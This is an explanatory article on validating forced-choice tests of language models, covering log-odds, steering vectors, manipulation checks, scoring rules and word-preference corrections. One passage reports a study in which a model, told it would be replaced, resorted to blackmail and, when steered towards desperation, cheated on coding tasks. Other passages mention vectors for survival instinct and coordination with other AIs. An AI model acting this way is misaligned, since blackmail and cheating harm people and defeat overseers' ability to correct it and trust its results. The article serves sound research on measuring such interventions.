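# Validating forced-choice tests of language models before interpreting an intervention

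## What a forced-choice test measures and how a preferred answer misleads

A forced-choice test of a language model is a prompt that makes the model pick among fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A and B. Researchers score it by the model's choice or by the probabilities the model gives to the answers. They often use such tests to check whether an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a model's activations, weights or prompt, worked. But the model may favour one answer before the intervention, and the intervention may push it towards one answer whatever the question. Either bias can create the appearance of an effect or hide a real one.

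In a hypothetical test, a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to make the model "calm". She asks the model 100 times whether it is "calm" or "tense", and it answers "calm" 99 times. When she removes the vector and asks another 100 times, it answers "calm" 98 times. The 99 is therefore little evidence that the vector worked, since two batches of 100 answers from the unmodified model would often differ by that much. The result does not show that the vector failed either, because a model that already answers "calm" 98 times in 100 has almost no room to answer it more often.

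### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A forced-choice test measures the next-token probabilities at the point where the answer should begin.

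The log-odds are the most convenient quantity for comparing two candidate answers. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's, measured in nats. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and at +1 nat the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. For single-token answers, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator and it cancels in the ratio. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, score their tests by this logit difference because it is likely to vary more linearly with a model's internal activations than a probability does.

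If 98% and 99% were the exact probabilities in the invented case, the odds for "calm" would be 49 to 1 without the vector and 99 to 1 with it, which are log-odds of 3.89 and 4.60 nats. The shift is the log-odds with the intervention minus the log-odds without it on the same item, here 0.70 nats. A shift of that size roughly doubles the odds and would move an undecided model from 50% to 67%. However, the counts are too coarse to distinguish it from no shift.

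### Steering vectors

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer reads a running vector of activations at every token position and adds its own contribution. This running vector is called the residual stream. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour towards a concept or trait. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method, in which researchers run the model on one prompt about love and one about hate, subtract the hate activations from the love activations, and add the difference to the model's activations during later runs.

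A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The method records the activations at that letter in one chosen layer, subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, and averages the differences across all pairs to get a vector. When the model answers a new question, the vector is multiplied by a chosen strength and added at every position after the prompt. Adding it should produce more of the behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less.

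Two features of the method matter for forced-choice tests. First, Panickssery and colleagues note that the activations always separate by letter, A from B, whether or not they also separate by behaviour. A carelessly chosen set of pairs can therefore yield a vector that partly represents "answer A". Second, the method adds the same vector whatever the model's initial activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the method's main limitations, because the strength setting alone does not determine how the steered model behaves.

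The "calm" vector is hypothetical but closely resembles a real one. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. The team then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a characteristic activation pattern for each emotion, including "calm". It judged these vectors largely by the model's behaviour. In the test scenarios, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that another system is about to replace it. An early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Steering with "calm" lowered that rate, and steering with "desperate" raised it. The team could therefore measure an outcome other than the word "calm", and the unsteered rate left room for change in both directions.

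### Manipulation checks

The researcher in the invented case may want to know whether a calmer model cheats less on a task, and she probably has little interest in the word "calm" itself. To answer her question, she must first establish that the vector made the model calmer. Experimental psychologists call this a manipulation check, a measurement that should show that an intervention changed what its designer wanted to change before anyone interprets its further effects.

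*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) quotes a 1953 warning by the psychologist Leon Festinger that experimenters can rarely assume a treatment will succeed or correspond to the concept they have in mind. Its main example is Stanley Schachter's work on whether anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants to expect a series of electric shocks. They rated their own anxiety, then said whether they would rather wait alone or with others. In follow-up experiments, the threat did not raise anxiety significantly overall, which Schachter could not have known without the ratings. He then regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and found a relation between anxiety and seeking company that the randomly assigned groups had not shown. This second analysis is only correlational, because people who report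 anxiety may differ from the others in many ways.

A check that the treatment worked matters most when the main result is null. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, gives two possible explanations for such a result: either the mental process under study has no influence on the outcome, or the treatment never altered the process. Of the 58 effect sizes from studies with a check, 56 had a successful one. Studies whose checks failed may go unpublished, but the checks may also be unable to detect a failed treatment.

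Passing a forced-choice test does not prove that an intervention changed only the intended state, or that it changed that state at all. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, distinguish checking that the intended state changed from checking that other states did not. A frightening film may raise both anxiety and anger, and a "calm" vector may also make a model more agreeable or more likely to choose pleasant words. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes a subtler failure. Experimenters ask people to recall an event in which they lacked control, then ask how much control they had. The answers may show only that people recalled the right sort of event, not that they now feel powerless. Similarly, a model could pass by producing the word "calm" because the vector carries the topic of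 calm.

Fayant, Sigall and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* that a check provides no relevant evidence about whether the treatment captured the intended concept, except in rare circumstances such as pilot testing. This objection is hard to answer when the check is a single question asked once during the main experiment. Such checks are the norm in psychology. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, a review of 348 manipulations from one leading journal, found that most of the checks were single self-report items and that about two fifths of the manipulations were supported only by looking plausible.

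The check can also disturb the experiment. Hauser and colleagues cite a study in which sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, except when the experimenters had first asked how they felt. The same problem arises with language models if the question and its answer stay in the context, but the researcher can easily avoid it by running the check and the main task in separate contexts from the same starting point. She can also pilot a dozen different checks before the main experiment.

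### An additive model of the answer

A simple model makes it possible to say exactly what a preferred answer does to such a check:

**log-odds = prior preference + evidence from the question + effect of the intervention**

The prior preference is the model's tendency to favour an answer regardless of the content the question is meant to test. Suppose this preference contributes 3.0 nats towards "calm", the content of the question adds 0.9, and the vector adds 0.7. The total is 3.9 nats without the vector and 4.6 nats with it, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 99% for "calm". The difference between the totals is the vector's 0.7 nats, because the prior preference and the content contribute equally to both.

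If the prior preference is instead 3.0 nats towards "tense", the same vector raises "calm" from 11% to 20%, which is still a shift of 0.7 nats in log-odds. So a fixed preference, however strong, doesn't distort a comparison of the same item with and without the intervention, as long as the researcher works in log-odds and can measure them precisely enough.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a close relative of this model from Bayes' rule. The log-odds that a language model behaves according to some concept, such as a narcissistic persona, equal a starting value, plus evidence that accumulates with the number of examples in the prompt, plus a constant times the steering strength. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements and measured the probabilities of "Yes"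 and "No" while varying both the examples and the steering strength. Across five persona datasets, the fitted model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

Their starting value, however, is a prior for the persona rather than for a word. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of their statements and "No" for the other half, so a general bias toward "Yes" should largely average out. They describe steering as a change in the model's prior for the concept. A test can mislead if its results don't distinguish that change from a change in the model's bias toward a word.

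The equation does not fit every case. Steering stopped having a proportional effect when the vector became too large, and some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, did not respond clearly at all. The equation also describes averages better than single answers. Tan and colleagues measured single items in 40 datasets and found several datasets where almost half the items moved against the intended direction. It is therefore safer to interpret a shift as describing a set of items than any one item in it.

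### Where the comparison still misleads

**Reading only the intervened run.** Without a baseline run to subtract, the model's existing preference for an answer remains in the result. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that models have behavioural tendencies before anyone steers them. Figures from Panickssery and colleagues for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat show how much this can matter. They are the average probabilities, over 50 test questions, of the answer that matched each behaviour. The last column converts these averages into approximate log-odds shifts.

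| Behaviour | Without vector | With vector | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | +0.55 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.83 | +1.30 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | +1.11 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | +0.70 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | +1.15 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | +0.82 |

Refusal has the highest score with the vector but the second smallest shift. The vector for coordination with other AIs moved the model further than the refusal vector did, even though its final score of 0.39 looks like a failure on its own.

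**Scores near their limits.** Close to 0% or 100%, even a large shift in log-odds barely changes the percentage. The top choice is even less sensitive, because it changes only when another answer becomes more likely. Pres and colleagues used a vector for short-sighted choices while the model completed a sentence in which a farsighted person chooses between a car now and a better one in a year. The steered model continued with "latter", the patient option, so the vector seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Without the vector, "latter" had 0.31 and "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens, the last of which had 0.004. The vector had therefore shifted the log-odds between the two words by more than 4 nats without changing the top choice.

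**An intervention that changes the prior preference.** Suppose the "calm" vector makes the model favour pleasant words in general. "Calm" is a pleasanter word than "tense", so its log-odds rise even if nothing else about the model has changed. The measured shift is then the sum of the effect on the property and the change in preference, and the comparison cannot separate them. A shift of 0.7 may come entirely from the change in preference, and a shift of zero may be a real effect of 0.7 cancelled by an equal and opposite change in preference. Repeating the same item does not help. The researcher needs a different question, whose answer should change if the model's word preference has changed but not if the model is only calmer.

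**Unequal sensitivity.** The intervention may also affect one answer more than another. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked better when the target answer was "Yes" or carried a particular letter, and that correcting for the model's unsteered preferences could not remove the difference. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines this difference by fixing a vector and its strength before changing the answer labels. When sensitivity is unequal, the size of a shift, and sometimes its sign, depends partly on the label.

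### Reliability, validity and the two kinds of error

A test with these faults can still be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. It is valid if the result reflects the property it is meant to measure. A model that answers "calm" to nearly everything will score 98 out of 100 each time, but that score has no bearing on whether the model is calm.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard account of the distinction for tests of hidden traits. Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" for an attribute that a tester postulates but cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. Construct validity concerns how far that attribute accounts for the scores. In an early example of the problem here, they describe a test of reasoning about data whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to say "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever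 the item. They also warn that high agreement among a test's items can lower its validity, for example when the items agree because test-takers favour one answer.

They also recommend a stronger check, which is to induce a change in the property and see whether the test detects it. The change must also appear outside the test. If coaching raises both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test measures something about the schoolwork, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. A steering vector can likewise change a model's test answers without changing its open-ended answers. When Pres and colleagues steered a model towards corrigibility and offered it lettered options, it authorised a change to its own programming. Given the same request without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

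Language-model tests often come without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmarks it reviews, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

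An invalid test can make a manipulation check wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the test indicates that the vector made the model calm when it did not. The researcher then runs her cheating experiment, finds no difference, and concludes that calm has no influence on cheating, although she never tested a calm model. In a false negative, the test indicates no change when there was one, and she discards a vector that works. This can happen even when the model's behaviour changes a good deal. Anthropic found that steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A check for desperation in the wording of those answers would not have detected it.

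## Choosing how the model answers and how the answer is scored

Before testing the "calm" vector, the researcher has to choose a form for the model's answer and a rule that turns the answer into a number. These choices can reverse a result. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. One set-up compared the probabilities of the answer texts, while another compared option letters and used different rules for scoring and averaging. The two rankings were largely opposite, and the training data that ranked first in one ranked last in the other.

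### Four answer formats

With option letters, the prompt lists the answers as A, B and so on, and the model replies with a letter, so it has to track which letter stands for which answer. Qian and colleagues found this format increasingly competitive as models grew, but their 2-billion-parameter models gave a clearer signal when scored on the answer text. Letters are equally short, so the length and familiarity of the answers' wording matter less, but the model may be biased toward a particular letter or position.

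Labels other than letters may work better. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), 11 open models rated depression symptoms from interviews. Digit ratings separated people who screened positive from the rest better than letter ratings did (a median AUC of 0.78 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Severity ratings have a natural order, though, so digits may not have the same advantage for unordered answers. Lettered options suit a capable model and answers that are long or unequal in length. They should not be the only test of a vector extracted at answer letters, because that vector may partly represent the letter.

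A yes-or-no question asks the model about a single claim, such as "Are you calm right now?" The model doesn't have to match labels or compare alternatives. However, it may have a response bias, a tendency to favor one answer whatever the question. The researcher should therefore word half the items so that "no" shows the property. Yes-or-no questions work best when one sentence can state the property and another can plainly deny it.

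The answer words can also serve as candidates. In what Qian and colleagues call a cloze prompt, the model never sees the candidates, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "calm" and "tense" as continuations. A hybrid version lists the answers in the prompt without labels. Cloze prompts only require the model to continue a text, so they suit small models and models without instruction training. However, the model's preferences for common words and short strings can affect the scores, and synonyms such as "relaxed" take probability that the researcher would want to count towards "calm". Cloze prompts are especially risky for testing the "calm" vector, because a vector that encodes only the topic of calm would make the word more likely.

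In the free-text format, the model writes an unrestricted reply, which a person or a classifier then sorts. Refusals and hedges remain visible, and no list of options prompts the model. However, the researcher needs many replies to estimate a probability, and the sorting adds errors. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of sorting replies to opinion questions. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time. A language model given no examples was right 35% of the time, and the same model reached 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies. Free text is the right format when the claim concerns what the model will write in ordinary use.

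### Scoring rules

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

**log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …**

Suppose the prompt is "Right now I feel" and the candidates are "calm" and "on edge". "Calm" is one token with probability 0.20. "On" has probability 0.15, and "edge" has probability 0.90 after "on", so the whole phrase has probability 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135.

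| Scoring rule | "calm" | "on edge" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.20 | 0.15 | "calm" |
| Summed log probability | −1.61 | −2.00 | "calm" |
| Mean log probability per token | −1.61 | −1.00 | "on edge" |
| Summed score, renormalised | 0.60 | 0.40 | "calm" |

First-token scoring takes little compute, but it counts every reply that starts with "on" as "on edge", including "on top of the world". It can also overstate an intervention's effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), an edit to a model's internal state produced the right first token in 82.7–92.5% of cases that the model had previously got wrong, but the right full answer in only 30.5–38.0%. First-token scoring can also miss an effect. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and increased a single activation just before the answer. The reply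 changed from 17 to 15, but the first token was "1" both times.

The summed log probability is the model's log probability for the whole string. Each extra token can only lower it, so long answers tend to lose. The mean per token is meant to remove this disadvantage, but in the example it changes which answer wins, because "edge" is almost certain after "on" and raises the average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) shows the same over-correction in tests of verb agreement. After early training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher mean than their one-token plural forms.

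A researcher can also divide the sum by the number of characters or bytes. *Evalita-LLM* (2025) explains that lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing library, reports accuracy as "acc" when it uses the plain sum and as "acc_norm" when it divides the sum by the number of bytes. The best divisor can depend on the model. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two commonsense benchmarks, but dividing by tokens worked better for some of the trained models.

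The plain sum is usually better for measuring a shift. Its penalty for length is the same with and without the intervention, so it cancels like any other fixed preference. Dividing by length rescales the effect. If a vector halves the probability of "on" and changes nothing else in the example, the summed log-odds for "calm" rise by 0.69 nats, but the difference between the means rises by 0.35. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses the mean per token on steered models, but compares raw differences only among answers expressed in the same way.

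Renormalisation divides each candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates, here 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335. It leaves the log-odds between two candidates unchanged, because both are divided by the same total. Qian and colleagues note that the results are the model's true probabilities only if the scores have not been corrected for length. Renormalising the means in the example would give "on edge" 65%, but that figure would not correspond to anything the model would do.

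### Candidate mass

The total of 0.335 in that calculation is the candidate mass, the probability that the model gives to all the listed answers together. Suppose instead that "calm" has probability 0.018 and "tense" 0.002. Renormalising gives 90% and 10%, or odds of 9 to 1. But the candidate mass is only 0.02, so the model would write something other than these two words 98 times in 100.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, document an extreme case. They gave models a short note about a passage, together with a multiple-choice question on it, and asked how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, and several models followed that instruction first. Qwen3-4B assigned the five permitted numbers a median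 total probability below one in a hundred trillion. Renormalising over those numbers still produced an ordinary-looking forecast for every item. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49.

They treat a median mass below 0.5 as a warning. They calculate the mass by adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, so it is an upper limit on the probability of the complete answers. They also recommend checking which token in the whole vocabulary is most probable and letting the model continue from it, which shows what the model would have written instead of one of the options.

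The odds between answer options can be informative even when the options have low mass. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer is true or false. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million on each of three Qwen3 models. Even so, the renormalised odds between them distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on one benchmark and 0.86 on another. The forecasts had failed at similarly tiny probabilities, so the only way to tell which odds were informative was to compare them with known outcomes.

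An intervention can change the candidate mass as well as the odds. Pres and colleagues tested a vector for short-sightedness using a choice between two cars. The words "latter" and "immediate" had a combined probability of 0.78 with the vector and about 0.31 without it, when the most likely token was "option", which could begin either answer. The log-odds between the two words therefore omit most of what the unsteered model might have written. A researcher should report the mass in both runs, particularly at high steering strengths, where a damaged model may produce unrelated text while its renormalised odds look normal.

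### Spellings, spaces and missing tokens

Low candidate mass sometimes means that the researcher listed the wrong tokens. "Calm", "calm" and "calm" with a leading space are usually different tokens, and the researcher should add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Adding them can change which answer scores highest. If "calm" has probability 0.18, "Calm" 0.14 and "tense" 0.25, the two spellings of "calm" total 0.32 and beat "tense", although a model that always writes its most likely token would write "tense". The researcher should choose the list of spellings before seeing the results. She also needs a rule for where an answer ends. Huang and Liu count a number only when a character other than a digit follows it, so "17" does not count as "1".

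A leading space can also affect the score when the answers are letters. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the next token may be "A" or a space joined to "A", depending on whether the researcher put the space in the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two versions on 15 models. Accuracy differed by as much as 11%, and the choice changed which model ranked first on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. The paper recommends scoring the space and letter as one token, which improved accuracy and usually made the probabilities better calibrated.

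Adding a space before each answer option fails if the tokeniser makes the space a separate token. Guo and colleagues added one to each option in a prompt for rating summaries, and on Qwen3-4B the total probability of the options' first tokens rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five ratings now began with the same space token, so first-token scoring gave every summary the same score. The safe procedure is to tokenise each answer as a continuation of the exact prompt and confirm that the first tokens differ.

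Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so some answer options may be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a common workaround for an interface that returns 20 tokens. The workaround divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but gives each no more than the probability of the least likely option returned. If no options are returned, it treats them all as equally likely.

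The workaround may be acceptable for estimating a distribution of survey answers, but it can badly distort a measurement of log-odds. Suppose A has probability 0.90 and B is missing from the 20 most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.99. The rule gives B the remaining 0.01, for log-odds of 4.5 nats. But if the twentieth token has probability 0.0001, B cannot have more than that, so the true log-odds are at least 9.1 nats. When no option appears among the 20 tokens, the rule treats the options as equally likely, even though the model was not going to answer the question. Reporting a bound or marking the item as unmeasured is better.

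### Refusals and pre-written openings

A model may also begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused about half of a set of opinion questions. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, although first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each. A researcher who counts refusals separately can tell whether the intervention changed the model's willingness to answer or its choice among the answers.

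The usual remedy for unwanted preambles is to write the start of the model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". With this opening, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token was a valid option on 99.3% of MMLU questions, up from 9.5% without it. Phi-4 improved less, from 10.7% to 41.2%. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer only with the options had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy. Prefilling also reduces a subtler error, in which the model's "A" looks like a choice of option A but is the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

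In the forecasting test, the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median candidate mass above one half on all nine models that Guo and colleagues tried. The AUC on the Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%, so high candidate mass did not make them good forecasts.

Huang and Liu point out that prefilling a fixed opening can change the measured preferences, because the model continues from different text than it would have written itself. An opening that commits the model to answering also makes refusal less likely, so it would be a poor choice for testing a refusal vector. In any test, the opening should be identical with and without the intervention.

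### Scored choices and written answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's highest-scoring option matches the one it chooses in its written answer. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions, each with the options in ten different orders. For Llama 2 Chat, the scored and written answers differed 66.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals explained only part of the gap. Telling the model to start its answer with a letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it.

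Including an example of the answer format could widen the mismatch between first-token scoring and written answers. When the example ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring of the largest Llama 2 model selected C about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. The mismatch also affected questions that have a correct answer, with the smallest Llama 2 model scoring 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens.

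A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token choices. In the only tested model where the two agreed, they were similarly robust. Results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 show that the difficulty persists in newer models. Cappelletti and colleagues report that prefilled first-token scoring is often at least as accurate as having another model classify free-text answers. However, two equally accurate methods can still give different answers on individual items, and accuracy cannot be measured on a question such as "calm or tense?", which has no correct answer.

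Written answers can be less informative than scored probabilities. Guo and colleagues also read forecasts from text that models wrote without a prefilled opening. These forecasts predicted the reader's success less well than the prefilled scores did, with an AUC 0.08 lower on average across four models. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, so its written forecasts barely distinguished between passages. Scored probabilities can reveal a small shift that leaves the text unchanged, while the text shows whether the scored tokens meant what the researcher assumed. She can use both and check how often they agree with and without the vector, since the intervention may change that rate.

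### Tests tied to one format

Pres and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on lettered questions for steering. They ask that an evaluation use open-ended generation, account for the model's confidence in its tokens, allow comparison across behaviours, and include a baseline. Their main example is the corrigibility vector that worked with lettered options and failed without them. The evidence for it is thin, consisting of one request to Llama 2 7B Chat, with one sampled reply shown for each format, under a system prompt telling the model never to let users change it. The example shows that the two formats can disagree, but not how often they do.

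Their larger experiment used 50 open-ended prompts for each dataset. GPT-4 wrote continuations that matched or opposed a behaviour, and the researchers measured how the intervention changed the log-likelihood of each kind, on a rescaled axis. They looked first at the quarter of the samples where the unsteered model favoured the behaviour least. Inference-Time Intervention, which adjusts selected attention heads, raised the log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. The vector for short-sightedness lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05, but it also lowered the short-sighted ones by 0.02. Comparing the two would show a gain of 0.03, even though the vector made short-sighted text less likely. Similarly, the corrigibility vector lowered the opposing continuations by 0.04 and the corrigible ones by 0.01.

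This experiment by Pres and colleagues does not fully meet their own first requirement. Llama 2 might never write the sentences that GPT-4 supplied, and scoring sentences written in advance still compares fixed answers. They acknowledge the mismatch but consider it less serious because they compare the same sentences before and after the intervention.

A lettered test can be defended when the claim is limited to lettered questions, as in "This vector makes the model choose the corrigible option in lettered questions." Pres and colleagues' own principle, that steering should be measured in the context where it will be used, also supports lettered tests for models that are used to make forced choices. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 configurations for model judges in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, quote a lettered question and read the judge's first A or B. A lettered test of steering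 such a judge matches how the judge is used.

The reply fails when the conclusion goes beyond what the format tests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* recommends different evidence for different claims. To show that a vector moves a score, a researcher should compare it with random vectors of the same size. To show that it controls what the model writes, she needs open-ended answers judged separately, and the paper found published vectors for which the two kinds of test gave different results. On the cheating task, the model with the "calm" vector will write at length and choose no letters. A lettered check can help the researcher find a suitable steering strength quickly, but she also needs evidence of calm in what the model writes.

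## Measuring preferences for particular words and answer strings

Any test that scores the text of the answers also measures how readily the model writes those words. A common word can score high whatever the question, and so beat a correct answer that uses a rare phrase. Researchers can estimate these preferences by scoring the answers with the question left out of the prompt. They then have to check whether the intervention changed the preferences.

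### Surface form competition

A language model divides a total probability of one among all possible continuations, so different wordings of the same answer must share that total. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and receives little of the rest, so "puddle" can score higher.

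*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a vocabulary of three words. Asked "Who barks?", a hypothetical model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. It puts 60% of its probability on the right animal, but if the options are "dog" and "cat", its answer is scored as wrong because "cat" has the higher probability.

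Models also tend to favour common words. In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose each label correlated moderately (0.67) with the label's frequency on the web. Asking a model for any number or word can also reveal favourites, such as 17 or "apple".

Competition between words with similar meanings can hide the effect of an intervention. Suppose an unsteered model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to "calm" and 0.05 each to "relaxed", "peaceful" and "tense". Steering with the "calm" vector raises "relaxed" and "peaceful" to 0.15 each and leaves the other two unchanged. The log-odds between "calm" and "tense" stay the same, although the total probability of the three calm words doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

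If the candidate mass is high enough, competition cannot change the top choice. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that unlisted wordings cannot change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to 0.45 at most. Listing the options in the prompt usually leaves little probability for unlisted wordings. With two worked examples in that format, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers from the instruction-tuned models they tested. Even when competition cannot change the winner, it can still distort the log-odds.

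### Dividing by a neutral prompt

The probability of a word is the probability of its concept multiplied by the word's share of that concept:

**P(word | prompt) = P(concept | prompt) × P(word | concept, prompt)**

A neutral stub is a short text that calls for the same kind of answer as the question but contains no question. If a word has the same share of its concept's probability after the stub as after the question, dividing the word's probability after the question by its probability after the stub cancels that share. The ratio is then the factor by which the question raised or lowered the concept's probability.

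Holtzman and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio as the score and call it domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

**score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | stub)**

Ordinary pointwise mutual information would use the answer's probability with no context. They found that such estimates varied wildly, since the models were not trained to produce them, so they used the answer's probability after a stub taken from the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", the stub is "because".

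Bayes' rule also shows why the division helps. P(answer | question) / P(answer) equals P(question | answer) / P(question), and P(question) is the same for every option, so ranking the answers by this ratio is the same as ranking them by how well each one predicts the question. Synonyms no longer take probability from each other because every option is scored on predicting the same string. Holtzman and colleagues checked this by reversing some cause-and-effect items. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When either phrase came first and GPT-3 had to predict that the bar closed, the log probability was about −12.

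In the barking example, suppose the probabilities after the stub are 0.2 for "dog", 0.2 for "puppy" and 0.6 for "cat". The ratios are 1.5 for "dog" and 0.67 for "cat", so the method selects "dog".

The correction can also reverse a large lead. In another invented test, a model reads a passage about a court case over fishing rights, and the prompt ends "In one word, this is about". The stub is the same ending without the passage.

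| | "ocean" | "justice" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the passage | 0.020 | 0.004 | 5 to 1 for "ocean" |
| After the stub | 0.040 | 0.002 | 20 to 1 for "ocean" |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 2 | 4 to 1 for "justice" |

The passage made "ocean" half as likely and "justice" twice as likely. Subtracting the log-odds of "ocean" over "justice" after the stub (3.00) from the log-odds after the passage (1.61) gives a corrected value of −1.39. In the additive model of the answer, this subtraction removes the prior preference and leaves the evidence from the question. The corrected odds describe the passage's influence rather than what the model will write, which is still "ocean" five times as often as "justice".

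### Content-free calibration and its successors

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar correction for tests with the same answers on every item. In one of their prompts, two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive" come before the review to be judged. When they replaced that last review with "N/A", GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability on such content-free inputs, so that both labels would get 50% on an empty review. With two labels, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds of "Positive" on every item. The constant is 0.48 nats in this example, so a review that scored 60% "Positive" drops to 48%.

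The preference depends on the whole prompt as well as on the labels. Zhao and colleagues report one case in which reversing the order of two example reviews lowered a model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. A content-free prompt should therefore keep the instructions, examples and layout of the real test, and change only the content being tested.

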